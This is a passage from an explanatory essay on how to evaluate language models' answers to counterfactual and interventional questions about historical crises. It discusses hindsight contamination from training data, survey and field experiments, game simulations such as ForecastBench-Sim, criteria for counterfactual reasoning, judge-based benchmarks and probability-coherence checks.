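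TinyLlama seemed to be an exception, with an accuracy of 0.93 when its scores were compared across dates, but slow changes in the text over the years probably explain that figure. If it were a real exception, its accuracy should have held up near the cutoff, where prompts differ in little except whether the model could have trained on text from their dates. Instead, accuracy fell to 0.38 for dates within three months of the cutoff.

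Removing suspect forecasts did not reliably help either. The best filter raised a trading strategy's Sharpe ratio from 0.22 to 0.37, but leaving out one model raised it to 0.38, and neither result could be distinguished from chance. The first version of the paper had reported a 49% improvement. Roy and colleagues withdrew that claim after finding, among other errors, that they had charged trading costs to the competing strategies but not to their own.

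These models are far weaker than today's best, and stronger models may leave clearer traces of what they memorised. But even a better membership test would address only part of the problem. A model can learn how the Cuban missile crisis ended from thousands of texts, so showing that it wasn't trained on a particular one does little to rule out hindsight.

### What this means for historical conditionals

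None of these studies tests conditional questions about historical crises, so the following points are inferences from how the methods work.

The jump at the cutoff is of little use for estimating hindsight about October 1962. It measures hindsight about events that ended shortly before a model's training did, when people had written relatively little about them. Historians have been writing about the Cuban missile crisis for more than 60 years, so a model could show no jump in 2026 and still describe exactly how the crisis ended. If the results are unstable over a few months of coding problems, extending a curve back to 1962 would be hopeless.

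Difference-in-differences needs a control whose cutoff precedes the crises. Suppose that an evaluator had a dated model whose training text ended before the Cold War, and compared it with a current model on crises from the Cold War and from 2026. With invented scores:

| | Cold War crises | Crises of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.05 | 0.20 | +0.15 |
| Dated control | 0.22 | 0.40 | +0.18 |

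The estimated effect of hindsight is 0.15 − 0.18 = −0.03, although the current model's near-perfect score on old crises probably comes from recall. The dated model scores poorly on the crises of 2026 because it has no information about the previous 80 years, so the assumption of equal changes fails. Comparing only the Cold War scores gives a difference of 0.17, but this difference also reflects the current model's greater ability. A dated model of equal ability would solve the problem, but the evaluator could then just test that model.

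There are also few crises to test on. Zhang and Stadie calculate the smallest detectable effect as 2.8 times the standard error. If the difference between two models' Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.25 across crises, 20 crises give a standard error of about 0.056, so the test could reliably detect only effects of about 0.16 or larger. Asking ten questions about each crisis would help less than having ten times as many crises, because answers about the same crisis are related.

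Even a perfect estimate of B would correct only the realised branch. In the earlier example, the blockade's true effect was 10 points, and hindsight raised the forecast of a Soviet withdrawal under a blockade from 60% to 80%. That improved its Brier score by 0.12, so an evaluator who somehow knew that B was 0.12 for this question could work back to the honest 60%. But the forecast without a blockade has no outcome and no Brier score, so it would stay as the model gave it:

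| Forecast without a blockade | Apparent effect before correction | Apparent effect after correcting the blockade forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| 0.75 | +0.05 | −0.15 |
| 0.85 | −0.05 | −0.25 |

The correction gives the right answer only in the first row, where hindsight had not affected the other branch. In the other two rows, it makes the estimate of the effect less accurate. A test that reports a corrected Brier score could therefore estimate the blockade's effect less accurately than one that made no correction.

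The recall query may be easier to adapt, because an evaluator can measure recall without an outcome for the rejected option. The evaluator would give the model only the names and dates of many crises and ask how each one ended, and would separately ask for a conditional forecast of what would follow from the rejected option. If those forecasts lean more strongly towards the real ending where recall is stronger, hindsight may be affecting them. Some lean is legitimate, since an adversary who was likely to give way under a blockade may also have been likely to give way under an air strike. The evaluator would therefore need to compare crises with similar amounts of evidence from before the as-of date. The test would also need to include obscure crises, because a current model's recall of the famous ones is probably complete, which would leave no differences in recall to compare.

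## Experiments and simulations, where the other branch can be observed

Evaluators can score both answers to a "what if" question only where the alternative also happened. Statistical corrections cannot supply an outcome for the air strike that Kennedy rejected, but randomised experiments and simulations let researchers observe both branches. In a randomised experiment, the control group shows what happens without the treatment. Researchers can also save the state of a simulated world, change one thing and run both versions.

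### Control groups

Suppose researchers want to know whether a message makes people more willing to get vaccinated. They show it to a randomly chosen half of the participants and show the rest nothing. Nobody experiences both conditions, but random assignment makes the two groups alike on average. If 58% of the first group and 50% of the second are willing, the message raised willingness by about 8 percentage points.

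An evaluator can score a model's forecast for each group and the difference between the two forecasts. Scoring the difference would expose a model that forecast 58% for both groups.

Experiments do not remove hindsight contamination, because researchers publish their results and models train on them. If anything, recall inflates scores more here than on historical questions, because published results usually include the effect itself, while the record of the Cuban missile crisis shows only how the blockade turned out. The evaluator therefore still needs experiments whose results cannot have been in the model's training data.

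### Survey experiments

For a study published in *Nature* in July 2026, the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The original researchers had all registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results that worked. Ashokkumar's team gave GPT-4 profiles of fictitious participants, including their age, education and political party, and had it simulate their answers under each condition. The predicted effect was the difference between conditions in the average simulated answer.

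The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted by GPT-4's cutoff. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 draft by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported correlations of 0.85 overall and 0.90 for unpublished studies, using a slightly different set of 476 effects.

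GPT-4 did no worse on the unpublished studies (0.90, compared with 0.85), but this is not very informative because those studies may have been easier to predict. The 0.90 itself is more informative because, if the stated cutoff is accurate, GPT-4 cannot have got it by remembering how those experiments turned out.

GPT-4 was much worse at predicting how large the effects would be. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that its estimates were about twice the real effects. The German newspaper taz reports in *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* that human forecasters exaggerate too. Correlation does not measure this error. If three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1. But a campaign that relied on those predictions and needed a gain of at least 4 points to justify the cost would choose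 the second and third messages, which raise support by only 2 and 3 points.

If a model always overestimated effects by the same factor, researchers could estimate that factor from past experiments and divide by it. They cannot make this correction for historical crises, because nobody has measured the true effect of any blockade.

The team also tested GPT-4 on 606 effects from 15 megastudies, large experiments that compare many treatments at once. The correlations were lower there, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Accuracy depended heavily on the model in an earlier study, *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), which compared forecasts of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for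 GPT-3.5.

Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) improved such predictions further by training models directly on past experiments, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. A model can learn from these experiments how people respond with and without a treatment, whereas an archive of crises would show it only the options that leaders chose.

### Field experiments

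Field experiments test treatments in ordinary life, for example by giving some families housing vouchers and then following their employment. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) uses 276 papers on such experiments, published in leading economics journals between 2000 and 2024. Claude 3 Opus extracted each experiment's design and conclusions, then wrote two false versions of every conclusion. If the real conclusion was that vouchers reduce employment, one false version was that they increase it and the other was that there is no relationship.

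GPT-4o read each experiment's design and picked one of three answers. It made 20 attempts at each of 1,261 conclusions and was right 78% of the time when told to reason first and 75% when not. The 33% expected from random guessing is probably too low a baseline, because journals tend to publish experiments that found an effect. A forecaster who never chose "no relationship" and guessed between the other two answers might be right almost half the time.

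The test also covers only the direction of an effect, because Chen and colleagues removed sizes from the conclusions, so "increases income by 30%" became "increases income". The model was right on nearly every attempt for 71% of the conclusions and wrong on nearly every attempt for 18%, so asking the same question repeatedly would give a user little warning of a mistake.

To check for memorisation, Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4o's accuracy on papers from different years. The version they used has a stated cutoff of October 2023, but it was most accurate on papers from 2024. They conclude that memorisation is less of a concern.

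This check is weak because it uses the date of journal publication. Economists usually circulate a working paper long before a journal publishes it, so many of the results published in 2024 were probably public before October 2023. The 2024 papers may also have had more predictable findings. Ashokkumar and colleagues used a better criterion, whether anyone had published or posted the results by the cutoff.

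### From an average to one leader

Even a perfect prediction of an average effect may be little use to someone advising on a single decision. In the earlier invented example, where an adversary is equally likely to be irresolute or resolute, a blockade does better than an air strike by 20 points on average:

| Adversary | Withdraws under a blockade | Withdraws under an air strike | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
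| Irresolute | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| Resolute | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Average | 50% | 30% | 20 points |

A large experiment could measure the average difference of 20 points very precisely, but Kennedy faced one adversary, and the difference is not 20 points for either type of adversary. An adviser needs to know how the effect depends on the type, which statisticians call an interaction. Models seem to predict interactions less well than averages. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions.

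Predicting a particular person is harder still. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a study in which digital twins, AI agents built to imitate specific individuals, did not yet reproduce those individuals' views.

A survey answer also has no consequences for anyone, unlike a decision in a crisis. Most experiments try to keep participants from affecting one another, since that would blur the comparison between groups, but in a crisis the forecaster most needs to predict how the other side will react. Khrushchev had to consider what Kennedy would do next, and Kennedy knew this. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, observe that researchers have limited guidance on when simulated participants support valid conclusions even about ordinary human behaviour.

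The survey results are the best evidence so far that a model can answer interventional questions without prior exposure to the answers. They concern how a population's average opinion shifts after people read something, which is very different from how one government responds to a threat.

### Simulated histories for human forecasters

Simulated worlds can include rivals who react to each other. The American intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, used such simulations to test human forecasters before anyone tested language models this way. Its programme had a practical purpose, because analysts who review a failure often conclude that they would have avoided it by, for example, double-checking their assumptions. *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, the programme's original description, notes that little research had measured whether such counterfactual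 claims are accurate.

In 80,000 Hours' *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock explains that analysts reviewing policy towards Iraq or Iran cannot rerun history, so they must infer what would have happened from the available clues. FOCUS therefore had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations, which researchers could rerun. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* reports that Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers formed a team to compete. Tetlock used the strategy game Civilization V to study counterfactual forecasts.

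IARPA says the programme helped analysts answer questions about how history would have changed if someone had acted differently. One competing team had more modest results. In *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, Widmer, Summerville and colleagues trained people on one of five simulations, including the board game Stratego and the card game Hanabi, and put them in teams of three. Each team spent 12 hours over six days on 18 questions about three altered games. Its members studied what had happened in the original games, drew up a causal model with at least five factors, made a forecast, discussed their disagreements and revised the forecast.

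Widmer and colleagues then compared ways of combining the members' answers. The best method included each person's earlier forecasts as well as their final ones, which improved the error score by 0.0066. Such small differences between methods do not measure the teams' accuracy.

One of the less successful methods is more relevant to tests on past episodes. When Widmer and colleagues gave more weight to members who had been more accurate about factual outcomes, the team's counterfactual forecasts got slightly worse, by 0.0019. The change is too small to show that factual and counterfactual accuracy are unrelated. But a historical backtest can score only factual outcomes, so anyone who uses one to choose a counterfactual forecaster is assuming that the two are closely related.

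### Copying and altering a game

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) apply the same idea to language models. They use Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on the Civilization series, in which computer-controlled civilisations found cities, develop technologies, trade and fight. They save each game at turn 60 and describe it in a report of roughly 300 lines, with maps. One report covers five civilisations, two of which have collapsed. The strongest, Komi, has about 19 cities and 261 gold. A model might have to estimate the chance that Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240.

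The game then continues to turn 270, and Lee and colleagues score the forecasts. No training text can contain the outcome of a newly generated game, and the models have no search tool. If a later model trains on the published results, researchers can generate more games.

The main test has 4,655 yes-or-no questions from 11 worlds. Among the nine models that Lee and colleagues examined in detail, average Brier scores ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1, the best, to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All nine could read the reports almost perfectly, so their difficulty was with forecasting. Their average score worsened from 0.205 on questions about turn 90 to 0.264 on questions about turn 270, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question. Developers have since released much stronger models.

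For an interventional question, Lee and colleagues copy the saved game, change one thing and let the copy run. In one pilot they switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and in the other they gave it 500 gold. The outcome of the altered game provides an answer to P(Y|do(X)).

In the earlier example of the president who might be willing to bargain, the conditional answer, 0.80, scored better than the correct interventional answer, 0.65. A simulation that imposes the blockade at random can reverse this misleading ranking. The other side then withdraws 65% of the time, so a forecast of 0.65 averages a Brier score of 0.2275, which is better than the 0.25 averaged by a forecast of 0.80.

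Lee and colleagues would also like to score ordinary conditional questions, P(Y|X), by collecting many games and counting how often events occur together. They have not yet released that part. With both parts, an evaluator could check whether a model answers conditional and counterfactual questions differently when it should.

### What the intervention scores measure

Lee and colleagues asked each model for a forecast without the change and another with it, then compared both with what happened in the altered game. The gain is the improvement in the Brier score:

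gain = (forecast without the change − outcome)² − (forecast with the change − outcome)²

If a model gives Komi a 40% chance of passing 25 cities, raises this to 60% on learning that Komi has become a republic, and Komi does pass 25 in the altered game, the gain is 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20. If Komi falls short, the gain is −0.20. All nine models had positive average gains in both pilots:

| Change to the game | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
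|---|---|---|
| Government becomes a republic | 0.029 | 0.057 |
| Treasury receives 500 gold | 0.013 | 0.062 |

The models generally moved their forecasts in a useful direction, but some of the improvement may need little causal reasoning. If a civilisation has 261 gold and receives 500 more, a model can improve its forecast of next month's treasury by adding the two numbers. Reporting gains separately for questions about the treasury and questions about cities or technology would show how far the models followed the consequences.

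A model's score could also improve simply because the question contains an "if", whatever the "if" describes. This would happen if the model's original forecasts were too confident and any condition made it more cautious. To test for this, Lee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 a placebo, a conditional question with no real change in it. The model's Brier score was 0.165 with the placebo and 0.169 with no condition, so the wording alone made almost no difference.

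With the real switch to a republic, however, the score was 0.360, which Lee and colleagues themselves describe as a sharp deterioration. They take it as evidence that the model responded to the content of the intervention. That seems right, but they do not say which version of the game they used to score the three sets of forecasts, and the interpretation depends on it:

- If they used the original game, a worse score is to be expected. Forecasts for a world with a republic should fit a world without one less well. The forecasts must have moved a long way, by at least 19 points in root-mean-square terms, but the score does not show whether they moved in the right direction.
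- If they used the altered game for the 0.360, Opus 4.5 did worse than a forecaster who always answers 50%, although it had been told about the change. That would be a striking failure, and hard to square with the gains of the other nine models.

Opus 4.5 was not one of the nine models, so the placebo does not directly check their gains either. A natural next step would be to give all nine the placebo and score every forecast on the altered game.

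Repeating each game would help more, because Freeciv involves chance. Two copies of the same saved game can diverge even if nobody changes anything, so a difference between one original game and one altered game may be luck. Lee and colleagues suggest running each version many times and comparing forecasts with how often the event occurs.

An evaluator could then score the estimated effect. In the earlier table on recall, a model that gave a withdrawal an 80% chance with a blockade and 50% without had the same Brier score as one that gave 80% and 75%. If repeated simulations produced a withdrawal 60% of the time with a blockade and 50% without, the first model would be 20 points too high on the blockade branch, and the second would be too high on both branches. The true effect would be 10 points, while the models estimated 30 and 5.

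ForecastBench-Sim asks what will happen after a change to a game, without first showing the model how the unaltered game ended. A test of counterfactual questions would have to show it that ending. The teams in FOCUS did study the original games, and an evaluator who let language models do the same could test whether they use the actual outcome as evidence about the situation, as answering a counterfactual question requires. The designer would have to decide whether chance events should turn out the same way in both versions. Reusing the same random numbers may not ensure that they do, because one extra battle could use up a number that originally decided something else.

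### From the game to a crisis

Lee and colleagues compared the models' scores in the game with their scores on ForecastBench, which uses real events. Across 30 models, the rank correlation was 0.43. It was 0.63 for forecasts 30 turns ahead, 0.17 for those 150 turns ahead, and 0.48 at the longest range.

This is some evidence that the game measures a skill that matters elsewhere, but the skill may be very general. The game scores had a similar correlation, 0.48, with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many unrelated benchmarks. The 30 models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.5, and a model that is far better at almost everything will probably do better at both kinds of forecasting. Telling two leading models apart would be a harder test of the game. More importantly, the correlation covers only plain forecasts, and nobody has compared the intervention gains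 with performance on real interventional questions.

There are reasons to expect poor transfer from Freeciv to real events. The game's rules are public, and models have probably read them, so a model can recall what a republic does. This is legitimate and isn't hindsight, but politics has no rulebook in which Kennedy's advisers could have looked up the effects of a blockade. The game's rivals also follow fixed programs, so they don't bluff in new ways, learn the forecaster's habits or worry about losing face. This matters because experts found that errors about leaders' incentives were among the main weaknesses in forecasts of real events.

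Lee and colleagues accept most of this. They acknowledge that the worlds are simplified and that skill may not transfer to adaptive, human-like adversaries, and they call the interventions demonstrations rather than a full benchmark. They reply that the game need only complement tests on real events. That is reasonable for comparing methods or finding particular weaknesses. In a related analysis, for example, about half of the long-range treasury outcomes fell below the model's 10th-percentile forecast. Real disasters are too rare for an evaluator to measure this underestimation of risk quickly.

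The human evidence on transfer is indirect and not encouraging. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock says that forecasting training transfers between subjects to a modest but nonzero degree, and he recommends practising on questions close to those that matter.

A more realistic simulation would be closer to those questions, and Lee and colleagues suggest simulating worlds in which language models play the characters. For historical crises, using language models this way could reintroduce hindsight. A model playing Khrushchev has been trained on accounts of him withdrawing the missiles, and might withdraw them for that reason. The simulation would then produce a contaminated answer key, and a forecasting model trained on the same accounts would score well against it. Inventing the countries and leaders would reduce the problem,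 provided the plot did not follow a famous crisis too closely.

A hand-built simulation of October 1962 avoids that kind of recall, but it depends on someone's view of how the Soviets would have responded to an air strike. If the designer gives an irresolute adversary a 50% chance of withdrawing, a model that disagrees will lose points, and repeating the simulation can't show whether the designer or the model was right about Khrushchev.

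Researchers could test transfer more directly by ranking models on how well each estimates the effects of changes in simulated games, then checking whether the same models best predict the effects in unpublished experiments. Comparing models of similar general ability would help separate causal skill from overall competence. Field experiments on bargaining would be especially useful, because the participants have something at stake and respond to one another.

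## Judging the reasoning when no outcome can be observed

An evaluator who asks a model what would have followed an American air strike on Cuba in October 1962 can judge only the argument, because nobody can rerun the crisis as they could a game. Historians and political scientists had the same problem long before language models existed, so their criteria are a sensible place to start.

### Criteria for a counterfactual argument

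In their 1996 volume on world politics, Tetlock and Belkin observed that their field relied on counterfactuals but lacked standards for evaluating them. They proposed six criteria, which Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, discusses one by one. An argument about the air strike would have to meet these requirements:

- **Clarity.** It states exactly what changes and what follows. "If Kennedy had ordered an air strike on the missile sites on 22 October" is clear, but "if Kennedy had been tougher" is not.
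- **Logical consistency.** The assumptions that lead from the strike to its result fit with each other and with the strike.
- **Minimal rewriting.** It changes as few well-established facts as possible. Kennedy's advisers had proposed a strike, so little else has to change.
- **Theoretical consistency.** It agrees with well-established theories.
- **Statistical consistency.** It agrees with well-established statistical patterns.
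- **Projectability.** Its assumptions have other testable implications, and the evidence supports them.

Even a small change to history can undermine a counterfactual by removing the situation it concerns. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, considers the seemingly reasonable claim that Richard Nixon would have bombed the Soviet missile sites in Cuba if he had won the 1960 election, which he narrowly lost. But a President Nixon might also have sent American forces to rescue the failing Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. If they had overthrown Fidel Castro, the Soviets would have had no communist Cuba to send missiles to.

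Virmajoki is less worried about such side effects. One example is the claim that Virmajoki would have eaten bread if there had been no oatmeal in the kitchen. Someone could object that if nobody had gone shopping, there would have been no bread either. Virmajoki thinks this objection confuses two questions, one about the likeliest way for the oatmeal to be missing and one about its absence alone. The difference resembles that between P(Y|X) and P(Y|do(X)). Lebow replies in effect that "surgical" changes are unrealistic because causes interact. Virmajoki's approach seems better for Kennedy's choice between two options already under discussion, but Lebow's objection is hard to avoid for a Nixon presidency.

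Projectability lets evidence count against a counterfactual even though nobody can observe what would have happened. After the Cuban missile crisis, many American officials and scholars believed that Khrushchev would not have sent the missiles if Kennedy had been firmer at the Bay of Pigs and over Berlin. This assumes that Khrushchev doubted Kennedy's resolve. According to Lebow, evidence from the Gorbachev era suggests that Khrushchev overestimated it. He sent the missiles secretly because he feared that Kennedy was preparing to invade Cuba and would use the navy to stop an open shipment.

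The criteria about theory and statistics are harder to apply. Lebow argues that international relations has no generally accepted theories, and Tetlock and Belkin themselves worried that each school of thought would produce its own favourite counterfactuals. Virmajoki would accept the disagreement and map what each theory implies. An evaluator could similarly ask a model to answer under each of several theories, instead of treating one theory as correct.

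Lebow also warns about long chains of events. A conclusion that needs five steps, each with a 50% chance given the earlier ones, has about a 3% chance. A story that runs from an air strike to an invasion, a Soviet tactical nuclear attack, American retaliation and general war may convince a reader because it is detailed, but every added step makes it less likely.

A model trained on text that reveals how an episode ended can work backwards from the outcome to write an argument that meets all six criteria. Lebow says his own list of criteria, which overlaps with these six, can help eliminate poor counterfactuals but cannot validate one. An argument with a vague premise, contradictory assumptions or a refuted claim about Khrushchev is poor regardless of what the model learned in training.

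### Scoring the steps of an answer

*The Illusion of What If* automates some of this work. Its test, WhatIfBench, has 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. Of these, 113 concern science and technology, 79 concern history and society, and 28 combine the two. GPT-5.4 marks each answer in two ways:

- For the process score, it divides the answer into separate claims and draws a graph of how they relate. It then checks each causal link, and the score is the percentage that pass.
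- For the rubric score, it gives the answer 1 to 10 on each of several criteria written for that question, such as whether the answer keeps to the premise, covers the main mechanisms and acknowledges uncertainty.

The final score is the average of the process score and the rubric score. If 9 of an answer's 12 causal links pass and it averages 6 out of 10 on the rubric's criteria, it gets 75 for process, 60 on the rubric and 67.5 overall.

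GPT-5.5 had the highest final score of the six models tested, 64.62%, and Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 59.11%. Every model's process score was 8 to 16 points lower on history and society than on science and technology. Among answers with a final score below 60, the rate of premise drift, which means departing from the premise, for example by reverting to the actual world, ranged from 14.5% for GPT-5.5 to 38.8% for Qwen3-Max and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gaps in the causal argument were more common in these answers, at 49% to 70%.

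The process score measures whether an answer spells out its reasoning, not whether the reasoning is correct. Under the instructions, the judge passes a link only if the answer states both claims and makes the connection between them clear. The judge does not have to decide whether the link is true, so "American planes bomb the missile sites, which makes Khrushchev homesick, so he withdraws" could pass. The judge must reject a link that only general knowledge supports, so a correct link that the writer left the reader to infer would fail.

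The gap between subjects also depends on the prompt. *The Illusion of What If* tried two prompting methods designed for counterfactual questions, CausalCoT and CoIn, on GPT-5.5:

| Prompt | Process score, science and technology | Process score, history and society |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.8 | 57.4 |
| CausalCoT | 64.0 | 68.3 |
| CoIn | 69.2 | 69.6 |

A prompt cannot teach a model any history, so a lack of knowledge was not the only reason for the low score on historical questions with standard prompting. GPT-5.5 may have reasoned better with the new prompts, or it may only have stated the links in its reasoning more explicitly.

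On WhatIfBench, answers that merely restated the question scored about 6%, and asking GPT-5.5 for longer or shorter answers changed its final score by less than a point. But the questions come from public sources, including Quora and the forum AlternateHistory, where people have often posted answers. A model could get a high process score by recalling a well-explained post, just as it could by recalling a historian's chapter on the air strike.

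### Judges that know the ending

The judge may have read the same books and posts as the models it marks. To check for favouritism towards models from the same developer, *The Illusion of What If* had Claude Sonnet 5 mark all the answers again. It ranked the six models in the same order, and their final scores changed by only 0.63 points on average. The original scores correlated with human markers' scores at 0.81 for process and 0.88 for the rubric, compared with 0.92 between human markers on both.

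This is good evidence that the marking is not arbitrary, but it does not rule out a bias that all the judges share. The training data of both AI judges presumably covers how the Cuban missile crisis ended and what historians think an air strike would have caused, and an educated human marker may know this too. Like Fischhoff's students, a judge could give more credit to reasoning that leads towards the outcome it has already learned.

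Suppose two answers about the air strike on Cuba are equally explicit and consistent, but one ends in general war and the other in a quick Soviet withdrawal. A judge trained on historians' warnings about escalation might score the first higher. To measure this, an evaluator could rewrite both arguments for an invented crisis. If the war answer scores 3 points higher than the other for Cuba but only 1 point higher for the invented crisis, about 2 points may come from the judge's training data. The evaluator could also hide the conclusion and show the judge one link at a time, whereas the process judge in WhatIfBench is given the full answer whenever it checks a link.

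### A reference written with hindsight

Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026), in *WORLDREASONER*, compare a model's causal graph with a reference graph instead of asking a judge whether the model's graph is convincing. Their benchmark has 345 questions about events whose outcomes are now known. A model answers from a simulated date, usually halfway between the question's opening and its resolution, and can search only articles from before that date. It gives a probability, its sources and, in some versions of the test, a graph of the events it predicts will determine the outcome.

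After each question resolved, an AI agent collected articles and explained how the outcome came about. A second agent turned the explanation into a graph and rated each event's effect on the outcome. The five highest-rated events are the key events. A model recovers a key event if its own graph contains a similar event dated within seven days of it. The evidence score is the share of the model's sources that also appear in the reference set.

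Chi and colleagues tested six models on 120 of the questions, and excluded any question that had opened before a model's cutoff from that model's results:

| What the model could use | Accuracy | Key events recovered | Sources in the reference set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own knowledge | 58.7% | n/a | n/a |
| Its own knowledge, with a graph | 56.6% | 4.9% | n/a |
| Search | 68.8% | n/a | 62.9% |
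| Search, with a graph | 64.4% | 9.8% | 58.5% |
| Search, with a graph, one day before resolution | 74.7% | 14.4% | 68.4% |

Searching helped most, while drawing a graph did not improve accuracy. A model that can set out a causal story therefore does not necessarily forecast better. When models searched and drew a graph, they had more relevant sources for their correct forecasts than for their incorrect ones (62.6% against 48.0%) and recovered slightly more key events (10.8% against 8.0%).

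The exclusion rule made a large difference to measured accuracy. Without search, GPT-5.4 answered 69.2% of all the questions correctly, but only 52.7% of those that opened after its August 2025 cutoff. Memory of the outcomes is the obvious explanation, though the recency or difficulty of the later questions may account for part of the drop.

The reference graphs also have problems. Human reviewers accepted only 68.3% of the 492 events they examined and rejected 23.0% for factual errors, such as a wrong date or a source that did not support the event. They did not check every causal link. A more fundamental problem is that the agent that decided which events mattered already had information about the outcome.

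A reference graph for the blockade of Cuba would probably include the Soviet ships that turned back and leave out a Soviet blockade of Berlin, which Kennedy expected but which never happened. A forecaster on 20 October who shared his concern would get no credit for it, however reasonable it was. A model that remembered the crisis could say that the ships would turn back, and in which week. Contamination would therefore raise the reasoning score as well as the accuracy, so a high reasoning score does not rule out that a model recalled the answer.

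No such reference graph can exist for the air strike, because no events followed it. The evaluator could still check that every source supports what the model says and, much as TimeSPEC does for single claims, that it dates from before 20 October. This would eliminate arguments that rest on invented or later evidence, but it would not show whether hindsight influenced the choice among genuine sources.

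### Whether the forecasts fit together

An evaluator can also compare a model's forecasts with one another, which requires no judge, reference graph or outcome. Let A be an American air strike and B a Soviet withdrawal. The rules of probability require that

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A)

If a model estimates a 30% chance of the strike and a 30% chance of a withdrawal if the strike happens, its estimate for both happening must be 9%. If its estimate for both is 15% when asked separately, the three estimates are inconsistent, because 15% would imply a 50% chance of a withdrawal if the strike happens.

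Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested ten such rules. One of their measures is the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the inconsistent forecasts. If a model gives probability f to an event and g to its opposite, this measure is

−2 ln(√(f(1 − g)) + √((1 − f)g))

The measure is zero when f and g add up to 1. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failure. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but they give about 0.06 because an error matters more when a probability is close to 0 or 1.

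On questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, forecasters that followed the conditional rule more closely had better Brier scores. The correlation was 0.92 for questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 for questions based on news. But the test covered only a few models from 2024, and the stronger ones may have been better at both tasks. Making GPT-4o mini more consistent on particular rules did not reliably improve its accuracy. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question also satisfies several of the rules, though not the conditional one, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

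Experts can be incoherent too. Lebow describes a study in which he and Tetlock asked foreign policy experts when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis became inevitable, and when every more violent outcome became impossible. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the experts gave a later time for the second. An evaluator could ask a model both questions and check whether its answers agree.

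Coherence checks can reveal when hindsight has contaminated some of a model's forecasts more than others, even if the strike has no outcome to check them against. Suppose a model, answering as of 20 October, gives the strike a 30% chance and says a withdrawal would have a 30% chance after a strike, but recall raises its overall forecast of a withdrawal to 95%. Even if a withdrawal were certain without a strike, the overall forecast could be at most 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.79, so the model's forecasts contradict each other.

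Complete recall is harder to detect. If a model gives the strike no chance and the withdrawal a 100% chance, it can assign any probability to what would follow a strike and remain coherent, because that probability is multiplied by zero. Coherence also doesn't show whether the blockade helped. In the earlier example of recall, a contaminated model gave a withdrawal an 80% chance with a blockade and 50%, 75% or 85% without one. If the chance of a blockade is 50%, these pairs fit plain forecasts of 65%, 77.5% and 82.5%. All three sets are coherent, but only the first two imply that the blockade made a withdrawal more likely.

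The conditional rule can also penalise a correct answer to an interventional question. In the earlier example of the president who might be willing to bargain, there is a 50% chance of a blockade, and a withdrawal follows in 80% of the worlds that have one, so the chance of both is 40%. The interventional answer was 65%. An evaluator who applied the rule would multiply 0.5 by 0.65, get 32.5% instead of 40%, and wrongly call the answer incoherent.

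A looser rule does limit the interventional answer to between 40% and 90%. The answer must be at least 40% because in 40% of worlds the president imposes a blockade anyway and the Soviets withdraw. In the 50% of worlds where he would not have chosen a blockade, the Soviets might always withdraw if he imposed one, which would raise the total to 90%. This range rules out extreme answers but not the mistaken answer of 80%.

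### Changing a fact

An evaluator can test whether a model is using the facts it is given by changing one of them and asking again. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of this for training but reports no results. The method would keep the real news up to a chosen date and then add invented articles that lead to the opposite outcome. For example, reports of engine trouble might precede the failure of a SpaceX launch that in reality succeeded. A model would have to reason from the articles, because its memory would give the wrong answer.

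In a test on the Cuban missile crisis, the evaluator could keep the real account up to 23 October and write two continuations, one in which the Soviet ships slow down and another in which they speed up and submarines join them. The model should assign a lower probability to a withdrawal in the second.

The same method works for the air strike because it compares two forecasts instead of a forecast and an outcome. One version of the briefing could report that Soviet commanders in Cuba have tactical nuclear missiles and authority to fire them, and the other could report that they have no such missiles. The model should assign a higher probability to nuclear escalation after a strike when it is given the first version.

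This test checks only the direction of change, so a model can pass it despite considerable contamination. Suppose that a change in the ships' behaviour should lower the forecast of a withdrawal from 60% to 40%. With an extraction weight of 0.5, recall of the real withdrawal turns these forecasts into 80% and 70%. The forecast still falls, so the model passes, but the drop is half as large as it should be. With complete recall, both forecasts are 100% and the model fails.

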